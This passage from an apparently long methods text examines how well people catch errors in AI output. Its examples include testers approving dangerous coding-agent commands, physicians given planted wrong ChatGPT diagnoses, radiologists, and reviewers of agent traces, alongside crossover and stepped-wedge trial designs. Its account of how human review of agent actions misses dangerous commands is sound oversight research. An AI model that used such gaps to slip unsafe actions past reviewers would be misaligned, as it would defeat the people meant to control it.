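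If the dangerous command wasn't placed at a random point in the session, the same figures could arise even if nobody's vigilance changed. Suppose it appeared 30 minutes into every session, when careful testers had handled 20 prompts and quick ones 60. If careful testers refuse 17% of dangerous commands at any point and quick testers refuse 5%, the refusal rate would be lower after 60 prompts than after 20 only because the testers were different. Anthropic also doesn't report the size of either group. If 100 testers met the command after 50 or more prompts and five refused it, the confidence interval for that group's refusal rate would run from about 2% to 11%.

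Anthropic also published no refusal rate for the ordinary prompts in the study, so nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity, d′, from the overall figure. The 3% in the same article comes from real users of the product, not the testers. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, d′ would be about 0.8, and if they refused 1%, it would be about 1.2. If they refused 13.6%, d′ would be zero, and the 143 catches would be no better than chance.

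The artificial setup could bias the result either way. A command that deletes every file is dangerous at work, but in a practice codebase it destroys nothing the tester values, so approving it may not be much of a mistake. Programmers doing real work might therefore catch more of these commands. They might also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which can make people more careful, and a command swapped in from outside may fit the task badly and stand out.

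Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was testing its own product and a poor human score made the classifier look better. Having the vendor record the decisions helps, but the choice of commands matters as much, because a set of commands whose dangers the classifier was built to recognise would favour it. Anthropic could address much of this concern by publishing the commands and the number of testers at each position, or by letting an outside group choose the commands.

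None of these limits makes it likely that people catch most dangerous commands. If programmers at work caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

### Wrong advice in medical trials

Medical researchers have planted errors to study how people use AI advice when they must reach their own answer and can ignore the AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The trial randomly assigned each physician to receive either unmodified recommendations for all six cases or a version with deliberate errors in three of them. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, an entry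 in a trial register, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. The cases came in random order so that nobody could detect a pattern.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

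These scores measure diagnostic performance, not how often physicians missed the planted errors. According to MedPath's entry, physicians earned one point for each plausible diagnosis and each correct piece of evidence, but 18 for naming the most accurate diagnosis as their top choice. Anyone who adopted a planted diagnosis therefore lost a large part of the score. The average also seems to cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some never saw the errors.

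The trial had no group working without AI, so the 28-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose physicians score 85 on a case with right advice and 57 with wrong advice. If they would have scored 75 without AI, the wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points, and right advice would have raised it by ten. If they would have scored 60, the wrong advice lowered it by only three. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would need to know which is closer to the truth. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced errors. Participants still made errors after 20 hours of training.

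The same team then used planted errors to test a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. This time both groups got the same errors, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence rating with a coloured light. The rating was the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red when the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that the group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

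The average score doesn't show whether red lights helped physicians reject wrong advice or green lights encouraged them to accept right advice. The lights may also work better on planted errors than on ChatGPT's own. If a researcher writes a false diagnosis into a recommendation, other models will probably disagree with it and the light will turn red. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and give the advice a high confidence rating. One of the three models was GPT-5.1, which is presumably more likely to accept reasoning like its own. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how much of the benefit remains.

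In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 and Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

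A 2026 study by Taib and colleagues separated the two by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpret the same 60 mammograms with and without AI. The set included real errors by a commercial AI system. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed (ten of 14) when they worked without AI, and 39% (five or six) when they worked with it.

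The AI's false alarms did no comparable harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with AI and 21% without. If Taib and colleagues had included only false alarms, they might have concluded that wrong AI output doesn't mislead experienced readers. Eye-tracking showed that readers searched the images slightly less when the AI failed to mark the right area (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47), which may explain the missed cancers. But ten readers with 14 cases of each kind are too few for a precise estimate.

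### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT might also have accepted it from a colleague, so trials like that of Qazi and colleagues show over-reliance but not automation bias.

Researchers could test the objection by giving a third group the same wrong advice, attributed to an experienced physician. Suppose physicians are right in 80% of cases without advice, 60% with wrong advice attributed to the experienced physician, and 55% with the same advice attributed to an AI system. The advice lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points when attributed to the AI and by 20 when attributed to the physician, so automation bias accounts for five points.

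The researchers would need about 1,500 independent decisions on wrong advice under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice in the first trial made only 66 such decisions.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a written diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the diagnoses, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

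Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI system made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but they were just as likely to be misled by it. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. However, each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the estimates are still compatible with a modest effect, such as the label changing the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about two.

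The study also shows how much people differ. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other physicians, the figures were 17% and 42%. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.12 between two decisions by the same person, close to the 0.1 used in the sample-size calculations above.

An experiment that changes only the label leaves out other differences between AI and human advice. A language model writes fluently about any case, and its text may persuade people even if they think a colleague wrote it. Gaube and colleagues note that timing also differs, since physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, while software may show its answer first. No single comparison will isolate "the effect of AI", but a study could vary these features separately.

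The wrong advice is just as dangerous to patients if the objection is right, but the objection matters more for deciding what to do about the danger. If people follow wrong advice whatever its source, a warning that the adviser is an AI system may achieve little, and a display that makes the evidence easy to check would probably help more.

### Why frequent planted errors flatter people

The AI was wrong in half of the cases that physicians saw in the two trials with flawed ChatGPT advice, in 28 of the 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' study, and in 12 of the last 40 in Dratsch and colleagues'. Serious errors are usually much rarer in real work, and people are worse at finding rare things.

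Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered image. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect worries airport authorities because very few bags contain a weapon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer, and decided more quickly that there was nothing to find. Researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

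When targets are rare, people mostly shift their criterion, which means they demand more evidence before they report a target. They remain about as able to tell targets from other objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding of earlier research.

A reviewer of permission requests might behave in the same way. Suppose her d′ is 2. In a study where half the commands are dangerous, she sets her criterion at 0 and refuses 84% of the dangerous commands and 16% of the safe ones. At work, where dangerous commands are rare, she raises her criterion to 0.8 and refuses 58% of the dangerous commands and about 4% of the safe ones. Her miss rate rises from 16% to 42%, though she can still tell dangerous commands from safe ones equally well.

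Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned whether each answer had been right. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can even lead them to count more borderline items as targets. A programmer who approves a safe command usually sees that nothing went wrong, which resembles feedback, so the prevalence effect seems likely for permission requests. Experiments on visual search can't establish that, however. Researchers should at least avoid telling people after each planted error whether they caught it.

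If the prevalence effect applies to AI advice, the medical trials make people look better at catching errors than they would be in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Total harm in clinics may still be no higher. A physician who misses 30% of wrong diagnoses when half of all diagnoses are wrong misses 15 per 100 cases. If she misses 60% when 2% are wrong, she misses about one. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command per session and caught the fewest errors of anyone in these studies. That fits the prevalence effect, but the task, the people and the stakes also differed.

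Planting errors can make people more vigilant, and some researchers have tried it as a remedy, with limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Any increase in vigilance would also distort measurement, because a firm that plants many errors may make the programmers it is measuring more careful than usual.

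Planting one error per person keeps errors rare and avoids clustering. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take 299 planted errors with no misses, so the firm would need 299 programmers. At 100 requests per programmer, that is about 30,000 requests, roughly a third of what the firm would need if it waited for real errors.

If the firm doesn't have that many programmers, it can measure the prevalence effect instead of avoiding it. It could randomly assign some programmers to get one planted error per 200 requests and others one per 20. If the first group misses 60% of them and the second misses 35%, programmers probably miss more than 60% of real errors when those occur less than once per 200 requests.

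## Crossover trials that compare each person with themselves

Some programmers read every command and others approve nearly all of them unread. If a firm tests a new warning by giving it to only one group of programmers, these differences make the warning's effect harder to detect. By the earlier calculation, the firm would need about 58 programmers, with 20 planted errors each, to detect a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. A crossover trial needs far fewer, because every programmer works both with and without the warning, in random order, and the researcher compares each programmer's own results under the two conditions.

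### The two-period design

In the simplest crossover trial, researchers randomly assign operators to two groups. Group 1 works under condition A and then B, and group 2 works under B and then A. Suppose A is a coding agent with the new warning and B is the same agent without it. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* breaks each operator's score into parts. Let α be the average number of misses without the warning in period 1, and Δ the effect of the warning. The period effect, β, is a change between periods that would occur under either condition, such as one caused by practice or fatigue. The last part, ξ, is the difference between a particular operator's number of misses and the average.

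| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (warning first) | α + Δ + ξ | α + β + ξ | Δ − β |
| Group 2 (warning second) | α + ξ | α + Δ + β + ξ | −Δ − β |

A careless programmer who misses five more errors than average does so in both periods, so ξ drops out of her difference. Subtracting group 2's average difference (d₂) from group 1's (d₁) then removes β and leaves 2Δ. The estimate of the warning's effect is therefore

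Δ = ½(d₁ − d₂)

Removing β requires some people to work with the warning first and others to work without it first. If everyone worked without the warning first, the comparison would give Δ + β, and practice would look like an effect of the warning. Practice can have a large effect, as it did for the unaided fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study.

The formula also matters when the groups differ in size. Suppose 30 programmers have the warning first and 10 have it second, the warning prevents three misses, and practice prevents two. A researcher who ignored the order and averaged everyone's change would conclude that the warning prevents only two misses.

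A crossover trial needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups, where r is the correlation between each person's scores in the two periods. Scores on 20 commands are more consistent than single decisions, because luck partly averages out. If single decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the correlation between that person's two scores is about 0.69. The trial then needs nine programmers instead of 58, or about a dozen after a correction for such a small sample. Each would face 40 planted errors instead of 20. This calculation assumes that the warning helps everyone about equally. A dozen volunteers also may not resemble the firm's other programmers.

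A two-period trial also can't show which programmers the warning helps. Even if the warning had no effect, a programmer who missed 20% of errors at random would have about a one in six chance of missing at least three fewer with the warning than without it. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) note in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* that people who seem to respond in one crossover often don't respond in the next. Estimating the effect on one person requires switching her between the two conditions several times.

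### Rotating the cases

A programmer shouldn't face the same planted commands in both periods, because she may remember them. The researcher needs two sets, X and Y, matched for difficulty, ideally by how often people missed each command in a pilot study. Matching is never exact, so the researcher should also rotate the sets across programmers.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Warning, set X | No warning, set Y |
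| 1b | Warning, set Y | No warning, set X |
| 2a | No warning, set X | Warning, set Y |
| 2b | No warning, set Y | Warning, set X |

When the groups are the same size, each set appears equally often under each condition and in each period. If people miss two more errors in set X than in set Y, the difference affects both conditions equally. But if set X always came with the warning, a warning that prevented three misses would seem to prevent only one.

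### A worked example

Suppose 40 programmers, 20 in each group, face 20 planted errors in each period. They miss these numbers on average:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3.0 (warning) | 5.0 (no warning) | −2.0 |
| Group 2 | 6.0 (no warning) | 3.0 (warning) | +3.0 |

The estimated effect is ½(−2.0 − 3.0) = −2.5, so the warning seems to prevent 2.5 misses in 20. The period effect is −½(−2.0 + 3.0) = −0.5. The researcher would probably conclude that practice prevented half a miss.

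Now suppose that programmers in fact miss 6.0 errors without the warning and 3.0 with it, and that practice makes no difference. Group 1 stayed careful after the warning disappeared, so it missed 5.0 errors in period 2 instead of 6.0. This is a carryover of −1, an effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later one. The analysis understates the warning's true effect of −3 by half the carryover, and also shows a false period effect of 0.5 misses.

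Planted errors could easily cause such a carryover. The warning helps programmers catch them, and anyone who catches several may suspect a test. Group 1 would then start period 2 more suspicious than group 2 and stay more careful even without the warning.

The same four averages also fit other explanations. Perhaps chance put slightly more careful programmers in group 1, practice did prevent half a miss, and the warning's effect is −2.5. Or the warning may prevent three misses in period 1 but only two in period 2, because programmers have begun to ignore it, in which case −2.5 is a fair average of the two effects. In *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, Senn and Hildebrand describe carryover as one way a treatment's apparent effect can depend on the period. To choose between these explanations, the researcher needs other evidence, such as what programmers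 said at the debriefing.

Comparing only the first period gives the right answer, 3.0 − 6.0 = −3.0, because no earlier condition could have affected it. But this comparison is between different people, so it is much less precise. If misses vary as in the earlier examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to −1, compared with −3.3 to −1.7 for the full crossover analysis. With 40 programmers, the crossover estimate would be more accurate despite its bias, with a typical error of about 0.6 misses compared with 1.0 for the first-period comparison. With 200, the first-period comparison would be slightly more accurate, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

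### What the design assumes

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Chance decides the order | A manager chose who got the warning first, or the groups differ in experience |
| Neither condition leaves a larger after-effect than the other | Programmers say they kept doing something the warning taught them, or the warning's effect is smaller in period 2 |
| The difficulty of the task is stable | The agent changes during the trial, or one case set proves much harder than the other |
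| Dropout has nothing to do with the condition | More people leave while working with the warning |

If both conditions make people equally tired, the fatigue becomes part of the period effect and cancels out. The same applies if the agent's commands become harder for everyone to judge in period 2. A change between periods biases the estimate only if it affects one group more than the other or alters how well the warning works.

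Dropout is harder to correct because only people who finish have two scores to compare. Suppose the warning prevents six misses for half of the programmers and none for the rest, an average of three. If half of the programmers who aren't helped quit because the warning annoys them, the average among those who finish is four. Researchers should report how many people left each group, and under which condition.

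### Why a washout may not erase a lesson

In drug trials, researchers usually leave a gap, called a washout, between the periods so that the first drug can wear off. The body clears many drugs at a known rate, and after five half-lives only about 3% remains. *Crossover trials* recommends using such knowledge to set the gap's length, and avoiding the design when carryover is possible. Konigorski and colleagues recommend repeated crossovers for treatments that start working quickly, wear off quickly and leave no carryover.

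Knowledge doesn't wear off in this way. If a warning explains that an option deletes files without asking, the programmer may learn this within a day and still know it four weeks later. A gap can help her forget particular cases and recover from fatigue, but it probably won't return her to the state she was in before the trial.

The choice of design should therefore depend on how the control works. A crossover trial suits a coloured border that helps only while it is on the screen. For a training course, researchers should compare separate groups instead. An explanatory warning may have some lasting effect, so a cautious researcher might plan from the start to rely on data from the first period and recruit enough people for that. A study of learning itself needs a design that measures how people adapt instead of trying to remove the effect.

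Even drug researchers often neglect carryover. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* examined 36 two-period trials and found no evidence that any had controlled for it. Only six trials gave any reason to think it was small.

### Why testing for carryover first misleads

In 1989, the statistician Peter Freeman showed that testing for carryover and letting the result decide the analysis can produce 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect much less than 95% of the time. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) sets out this procedure, in which the researcher uses both periods if the test finds no carryover and only the first if it finds some.

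The test is weak, which is part of the problem. It compares the groups' total misses over both periods, which were 8.0 and 9.0 in the worked example. Stable differences between people cancel when the researcher subtracts one period from the other, but not when she adds them. With 40 programmers and a significance threshold of 10%, the test would detect the carryover of −1 only about 15% of the time.

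*Crossover trials* describes a trial in which 29 children took a drug for bed-wetting for 14 days and a placebo for another 14. The standard analysis found that the drug added 2.0 dry nights (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.3). The estimated carryover of −3.2 nights was not statistically significant, but its interval (−8.2 to 1.8) was too wide to rule out carryover or estimate it reliably. Including carryover in the analysis reduced the drug's estimated effect to 0.5 nights.

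A positive test causes a different problem. Suppose the warning does nothing and there is no carryover, but chance puts several careless programmers in group 2. Their misses raise the group's total, so the test wrongly indicates carryover. The researcher then compares the groups using only period 1, when the careless programmers worked without the warning, and concludes that the warning helps. In trials like the worked example, this comparison would find a significant effect in about 42% of such false alarms, instead of the intended 5%. Across all trials, the full procedure would find a nonexistent effect about 9% of the time.

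Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. For example, *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* detected carryover in a calculation test and analysed only that test's first-period data, but analysed both periods for two other tests in which it had not detected carryover. Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the data, based on what they know about how the control works.

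### Yes/no outcomes

If each programmer faces only one planted error per period, her score is either a catch or a miss. Suppose 100 programmers take part, 50 in each group. Fifty catch both errors and 25 miss both, so the results of these 75 don't show whether the warning helps. Of the other 25, 18 catch only the error that came with the warning and seven catch only the one without it. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no data, compares the 18 with the seven. Their ratio, about 2.6, estimates how much the warning multiplies a programmer's odds of catching an error.

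This calculation ignores the order, but splitting the 25 by group brings it back in:

| | Caught only the period 1 error | Caught only the period 2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (warning first) | 8 | 5 |
| Group 2 (warning second) | 2 | 10 |

In group 1, 8 programmers caught only the error with the warning and 5 caught only the error without it. In group 2, the counts were 10 and 2. Practice lowers the first ratio and raises the second, so multiplying the two cancels its effect. The square root of (8 ÷ 5) × (10 ÷ 2) is about 2.8, so the warning multiplied the odds by an estimated 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 7.3). The same counts imply that practice multiplied the odds by about 1.8. The Mainland–Gart test uses these counts to check whether the warning's effect could be due to chance.

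When each programmer makes many decisions, researchers usually fit a mixed-effects logistic regression instead. This model estimates how the condition and the period change the odds of a catch, while allowing for each person's starting level. It can also allow for differences in difficulty between cases.

### Studies with several readers and many cases

In reader studies, several doctors often read the same set of medical scans with and without AI. The readings cluster by doctor and by scan, so adding scans reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the scans. Trials in which programmers review commands have the same limit. If a warning's effect varies between programmers with a standard deviation of two misses, a trial of six programmers has a standard error of about 0.8 misses, however many commands each one reviews.

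The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, a common way to handle this, recalculates each reader's accuracy with one case left out at a time. This shows how much the results depend on particular cases, and the method then accounts for variation among both cases and readers.

### A heart-scan study in which the order wasn't random

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps cardiologists recognise a severely narrowed heart valve on ultrasound. Five cardiologists from one US hospital each read 200 scans twice, once with AI and once without. Independent experts had established that 100 of the patients had severe disease.

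For each cardiologist, a program randomly chose which 100 scans would come with AI in the first session, and the scans swapped conditions after a four-week washout. But the order of the two conditions within the first session wasn't randomised. All five cardiologists first read 100 scans without AI. They then received the study protocol, an explanation of the study's purpose and training on the AI, and read the other 100 with its help. Playford and colleagues don't state the order within the second session.

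In the first session, the cardiologists therefore used AI only after they had gained practice, received the training and learned what the study was about. A cardiologist who learns that a study concerns missed valve disease may look harder for it even without AI. Swapping the scans removes differences in their difficulty but not this problem. The second session only reduces it, because by then the cardiologists had the same knowledge under both conditions. Suppose practice and the briefing together raised the share of severe cases they recognised by 4 percentage points from then on. All of the readings with AI would benefit, but only half of those without it, so the measured benefit of AI would be 2 percentage points too high.

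The observed improvement was about that small. Cardiologists recognised 79.4% of severe cases without AI and 83.8% with it, a difference of 4.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 9.2). The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen severe case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-severe one. This area rose from 0.865 to 0.883, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

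Playford and colleagues also report that the cardiologists missed 20.6% of severe cases before they knew about the AI or the purpose of the study. But that figure must include readings from the second session, which came after the briefing. Five cardiologists reading 50 severe cases each make 250 readings per session, and 20.6% of 250 is not a whole number. It is exactly 103 of the 500 readings of severe cases that they made without AI across both sessions, half of them after the briefing. Separate results for the two sessions would help show how much the briefing mattered.

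The study gives better evidence of under-reliance. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, yet the cardiologists still failed to diagnose 16.2% of them when they could see its output. This evidence doesn't depend on the comparison with unaided reading. The cardiologists could over-rely on a false alarm only in the 18 of 50 moderate cases that the AI also flagged. Because the AI never missed a severe case, the study can't show what would happen if it did.

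The result is also fragile because there were so few readers. The hospital withdrew a sixth cardiologist for a major breach of the protocol. In a later analysis, Playford and colleagues excluded another cardiologist, whose accuracy had worsened with AI, and the improvement became significant (0.028, p = 0.005). This is weak evidence that AI helps, because removing the person with the worst result would raise the average even if the AI did nothing. The AI's manufacturer sponsored the study, but an independent statistician analysed the data and the main result did not favour the product.

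### Three designs in one radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the same problems by running three designs side by side. The 227 radiologists judged how likely it was that chest X-rays showed various abnormalities under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI's estimates added, or with both added. Five chest specialists had assessed every case, and the average of their opinions served as the correct answer.

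| | Radiologists | Cases for each | Order of conditions | Does anyone see a case twice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60, in four sets of 15 | Random | No |
| Design 2 | 33 | 60, under all four conditions | Random, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Yes, once in each session |
| Design 3 | 35 | 50, with and without AI | Always without AI first | Yes |

Each design avoids a weakness of another. Design 1 avoids any memory of earlier cases, but can't show how a radiologist changes her mind about a particular patient. Design 2 can show this if she has forgotten the AI's earlier estimates. In design 3 she hasn't seen any AI estimates when she first reads a case, so she can't be remembering them. However, a second look might help her even without AI.

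AI assistance made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Without AI or clinical history, their probability estimates differed from the correct answer by an average of 0.226, and AI changed this gap by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The radiologists did use the AI's advice, moving their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The advice made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history reduced the gap by 4%.

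Agarwal and colleagues checked the crossover results using only the first condition each radiologist met in designs 1 and 2, which no earlier condition could have affected. The effect of AI was +0.011, again not significant. The standard error was 0.018, more than four times that of the crossover estimate, partly because the check used only about an eighth of the data. The result shows no sign of serious carryover, but it is too imprecise to rule out a modest amount.

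A more direct check tested whether the washout was long enough. When radiologists in design 2 saw a case again, their estimates moved towards the AI's if they could see its estimate at the time, but not if they had seen it only in the previous session. Two weeks therefore seems long enough for radiologists to forget what the AI estimated for a particular patient, though they may still remember general lessons, such as when the AI tends to be wrong.

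The clearest period effect was on speed, with radiologists in design 2 taking about 80 seconds less per case in the fourth session than in the first. Accuracy may also have improved, since the gap from the correct answer shrank by about 0.02, but Agarwal and colleagues report no evidence of order effects on quality. Neither change biases their estimate of AI's effect, because every session included all four conditions in random order.

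The fixed order in design 3 gave almost exactly the same effect of AI on accuracy as the random orders, so practice alone may not have distorted the cardiologists' accuracy much in the heart-scan study. But Agarwal and colleagues left design 3 out of their analysis of reading times because radiologists had become faster by the time they used the AI. In their other designs, AI slowed radiologists by about 4%. Playford and colleagues report that AI cut reading time by 86 seconds per scan, or 24%, but some of that saving probably came from practice.

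### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether people can find mistakes by reading an agent's trace, its record of the steps it took. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that uses a web browser to answer questions. Each of the three studies had 12 participants from a large technology company. The first study explored how people check the agent's work and didn't compare conditions. In the other two, each participant used every display.

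The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People recognised 39% of the agent's wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a text that cited evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The order was random, but each summary was used for a different set of three tasks, and the agent got only two in each set wrong. The flowchart may have done worst because its tasks were hardest. Comparing people with themselves doesn't correct for differences between tasks. Rotating the tasks between the summaries would have helped.

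In the third study, twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with an improved version that added a checklist linked to the evidence. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. This time, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced both the order of the displays and which set of tasks went with each. People judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the improved one.

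The new display raised the number of correct judgements from 35 to 37 out of 48 only because people made two fewer needless refusals. The published results imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers under each condition, a miss rate of 46%. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6).

A sample this small can't show that the new display has no effect on misses. Even if the decisions were independent, the results would be compatible with a difference of about 28 percentage points in either direction. Carryover could also hide a benefit. The checklist shows assumptions the agent made, for example about whether a museum visitor lives in the state, and someone who used it first might keep looking for such assumptions in the ordinary trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report results by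 order, and with six people in each order they could hardly have detected a difference between the two.

They also report that people found mistakes faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. This comparison covers only the wrong answers that people correctly rejected. These could come from different people and different tasks under the two conditions, so the comparison loses the main advantage of a crossover trial. Across all answers, the average time fell only from 233 to 221 seconds.

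## Measuring how error changes with repeated use

The way people use a tool changes with experience. A programmer who receives an AI checker for her coding agent's commands may study its verdicts in the first week and accept them without reading them by the third month, or she may learn when it tends to be wrong. Such lasting changes complicate a crossover trial because they carry over from one condition to the next, but a firm that plans to use the checker for years needs to measure them.

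Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that describe how people adapt to a tool, and propose a trial that can estimate all four. They wrote mainly with doctors in mind, but the method also suits the checker. The checker recommends approving or refusing each command the agent proposes, and the programmer decides.

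### Four effects

Suppose a firm tests the checker for five months. In month 5, it measures how many unsafe commands programmers catch, depending on their history with the checker.

| History with the checker | Unsafe commands caught in month 5 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% |
| Had it from the start | 65% |
| Received it for the first time in month 5 | 80% |
| Had it for four months and lost it in month 5 | 52% |

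Let Y stand for the share caught in a given month. The four effects in that month are

global effect: τ = Y(always) − Y(never) = 65 − 60 = +5

immediate effect: δ = Y(new) − Y(never) = 80 − 60 = +20

habituation effect: Δ = Y(always) − Y(new) = 65 − 80 = −15

skilling effect: λ = Y(lost) − Y(never) = 52 − 60 = −8

The global effect is the firm's gain by month 5 if everybody has the checker from the start. The immediate effect is the checker's effect on someone who has never used it, and the habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes. The skilling effect shows how people perform without the checker after relying on it. A negative value means deskilling, and a positive value means people learned something from using the checker.

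Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels Y(new), so τ = δ + Δ, which in the example is 20 − 15 = 5 points. The checker helps new users considerably, but repeated use has removed three quarters of the benefit by month 5. A one-month trial would probably have shown a gain near 20 points, overstating the long-run benefit. If a trial had measured only the global effect in month 5, the checker would have looked almost useless, and the firm might have dropped a good tool when the real problem was keeping people attentive.

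The four effects don't explain why the benefit shrank. Programmers may have begun to accept every verdict, or they may have tired of the checker and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. The firm could also look at which unsafe commands programmers approved. They are over-relying on the checker if it had wrongly recommended most of those commands, and ignoring it if it had flagged most of them.

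The signs can also be reversed. A tool that confuses people at first and helps them later has a negative immediate effect and a positive habituation effect. Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise with such a tool before they use it on real decisions, or making its display easier to learn.

Following one group over time can't isolate habituation, because other things change too. Between month 1 and month t, the change in the global effect is

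τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

If the agent's commands become harder to judge, the checker may help new users in month 5 more than it helped new users in month 1. That difference is δₜ − δ₁, and only Δₜ comes from repeated use. The decline Anthropic reported over a session of permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way, and including testers who saw their first prompt late in the session would have helped to resolve this.

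### The stepped double wedge

To estimate the four effects, the firm needs people with all four histories in the same month. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people receive a tool at staggered times. Wang and Baiocchi add people who lose it at staggered times, which makes a second wedge. With 100 programmers and five months, the schedule looks like this:

| Group | People | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
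|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gain in month 2 | 10 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Gain in month 3 | 10 | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Gain in month 4 | 10 | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| Gain in month 5 | 12 | – | – | – | – | AI |
| Lose in month 2 | 7 | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Lose in month 3 | 7 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
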